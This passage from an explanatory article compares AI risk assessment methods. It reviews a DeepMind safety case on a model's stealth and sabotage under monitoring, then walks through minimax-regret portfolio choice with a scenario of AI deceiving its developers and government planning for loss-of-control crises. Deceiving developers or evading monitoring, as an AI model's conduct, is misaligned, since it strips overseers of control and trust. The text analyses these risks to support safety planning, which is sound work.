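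This gap makes the rest of the case hard to judge. Barrett and colleagues thought the tests gave "moderate" support to the claim that the model lacked great stealth on the chosen tasks, but only "weak" support to the same claim about real use. Weak support might be enough for a research tool with ten users and no access to important systems, but it would be far too little for an agent that edits Android's code. The safety case also did not define severe harm, set a target for reducing risk or estimate the remaining risk.

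Something like a matrix works well for a coarse rating of criticality, because the rating decides only how thorough the assessment should be. The reviewers also described the strength of evidence in words instead of numbers, explaining that many of the tests overlapped and that any probabilities would have been very subjective.

Their review is also limited because they had little contact with Google DeepMind and could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it as research. Bloomfield helped to develop the review method, so some of the faults are departures from a format that Google DeepMind may never have meant to follow. The missing criticality analysis is a fault whether or not the case follows that format. Barrett and colleagues regard the gaps as typical of the field, and praise the company for publishing a case that outsiders could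 examine.

Such scrutiny takes a lot of work. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week for three months, or four person-months in total, on a single round for one safety case. They assessed some questions individually before discussing them, to avoid influencing one another.

Safety cases also don't replace risk models. Touzet and colleagues argue that a safety case isn't meant to estimate how likely or severe each harm is, so it should draw on a risk model for those estimates. In the sabotage example, the claim in a safety case might be that monitoring and review together keep the risk acceptably low. The Bayesian network would give an estimate of that risk and show which evidence the claim depends on most.

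### Choosing without knowing the odds

A fault tree needs probabilities, and a safety case needs a convincing argument about a particular system. Someone choosing a research portfolio for the next ten years may have neither. Robust decision making is meant for this situation. Analysts use it to look for options that do tolerably well across many scenarios, without having to agree on how likely each one is.

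Mengesha and colleagues use the UK's pandemic planning to illustrate the danger of preparing for one expected future. Influenza topped the country's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the resulting preparations did not account for a disease that people without symptoms could spread, such as COVID-19.

The next example compares three safety portfolios in three scenarios: slow AI progress, fast progress, and AI systems that deceive their developers. Exactly one scenario will occur. The invented figures are the chances of a catastrophe remaining under each portfolio.

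| Portfolio | Slow | Fast | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1% | 20% | 30% |
| Q | 3% | 10% | 12% |
| R | 5% | 6% | 25% |

No portfolio is best in every scenario. One way to choose is to calculate regret, the difference between a portfolio's result and the best result available in that scenario. In the fast scenario, for example, R is best at 6%, so Q's regret is 4 percentage points.

| Portfolio | Slow | Fast | Deceptive | Largest regret |
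|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 14 | 18 | 18 |
| Q | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| R | 4 | 0 | 13 | 13 |

The minimax regret rule selects the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is Q. Someone who picks Q will be at most 4 points worse off than with the best choice, whatever happens. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies the rule to climate policy, comparing each policy's largest regret across different models of the world. The rule is fairly common in environmental research.

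A matrix might show the same portfolios in colours, with green for a risk up to 5%, amber up to 15% and red above that.

| Portfolio | Slow | Fast | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Green | Red | Red |
| Q | Green | Amber | Amber |
| R | Green | Amber | Red |

Q now looks at least as good as R in every scenario and better in one, so there seems to be no reason ever to choose R. But the colours hide the fast scenario, where R leaves a risk of 6% and Q leaves 10%. Suppose the funder thinks that slow progress has a 20% chance, fast progress 75% and deception 5%:

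Q: (0.20 × 3%) + (0.75 × 10%) + (0.05 × 12%) = 8.7%

R: (0.20 × 5%) + (0.75 × 6%) + (0.05 × 25%) = 6.75%

R is clearly better on these weights. The coloured table would be adequate for a funder whose only rule was to avoid any risk above 15%, because Q is the only portfolio without a red cell. It would not be adequate for a funder who wants the lowest average risk.

The numerical table also shows how precisely the funder needs to know the odds. If slow progress keeps its 20% chance, R has the lower average risk when deception is less than about 16% likely, and Q has the lower one above that. Two advisers who put deception at 2% and 10% can therefore agree on R, but a disagreement between 10% and 30% is worth settling because it changes which option has the lower risk.

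Rules that ignore probabilities also have drawbacks. *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) examines an investor who doesn't know an asset's average return. If that return might be zero, following a worst-case rule means never investing, even if the investor thinks a gain is more likely. A minimax regret policy was less cautious, but it fit the earliest returns too closely and failed to adjust when conditions changed. A safety funder could make a similar mistake by choosing Q during slow progress and never reviewing the choice.

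Leaving out a scenario can also change which option is best. If theft of the model were added as a fourth scenario, with a remaining risk of 20% for P, 40% for Q and 8% for R, Q's largest regret would rise to 32 points and R would become the best choice.

Adding an option that nobody wants can change which portfolio the rule picks. Suppose portfolio A leaves risks of 2% and 9% in two scenarios, and B leaves 8% and 4%. Their largest regrets are 5 and 6 points, so the rule picks A. Adding a third portfolio with risks of 30% and 0% raises A's largest regret to 9 points and leaves B's at 6. The rule now picks B, although the risks under A and B haven't changed.

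False precision also remains a problem. The method doesn't require an estimate of how likely deception is, but the 12% risk that Q would leave if deception happened is still an estimate. An analyst should repeat the calculation with a range for each cell. For example, if Q's risk in the fast scenario could be anywhere from 5% to 18%, its largest regret could be anywhere from 2 to 12 points. Q would still do better than R, whose largest regret is 13 points, provided that the other figures are about right.

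### Planning for AI crises by capability

Mengesha and colleagues apply this approach to governments. Their rows are capabilities, meaning things a government can do, such as cutting off access to a dangerous AI system. Their columns are crisis scenarios in four groups: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks.

Raters don't estimate how likely a scenario is. They first answer three yes-or-no questions about a capability:

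- Does the scenario create a need for it?
- Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation?
- Would the response fail without it?

They then rate the measure's effectiveness and side effects on separate three-point scales. They don't combine the two ratings, so a highly effective measure with terrible side effects doesn't look average.

Users can then apply different decision rules to the same ratings. A "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability helps at least partly without severe side effects. Unlike the regret in the portfolio example, this doesn't compare the capability with the best alternative. Another rule counts only the scenarios in which the capability would change the course of the crisis. If a capability ranks highly under most of the rules, a government can start building it before agreeing on how cautious to be.

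In a pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under nearly every rule. But under the rule that counts only decisive measures, mobilising institutions counted as decisive in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing deployed AI systems. An average score would have obscured the fact that coordination was often useful but rarely decisive.

The pilot is too small to guide spending. The team did all the rating itself, covering only 13 of 65 capabilities and rating each at most twice. It presents the results as an illustration of the method. Completing the table for 28 scenarios with several raters would take thousands of judgements.

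Leaving out probabilities doesn't make the method neutral either. If every scenario counts equally, a threat with ten scenarios has ten times the influence of a threat with one. Mengesha and colleagues point to an earlier American planning exercise in which 12 of 15 scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. They reduce this problem by choosing a few features in advance, such as whether anyone intends the harm, and looking for a scenario to fit each combination. The choice of features still affects the result, but readers can see that choice and object to it.

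The rankings also treat capabilities one at a time. To keep ratings consistent, raters assume that the capabilities a measure depends on are missing and that the capabilities needed after it are in place. But some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities, so a government that funded only the top six might still be unable to respond to those crises at all.
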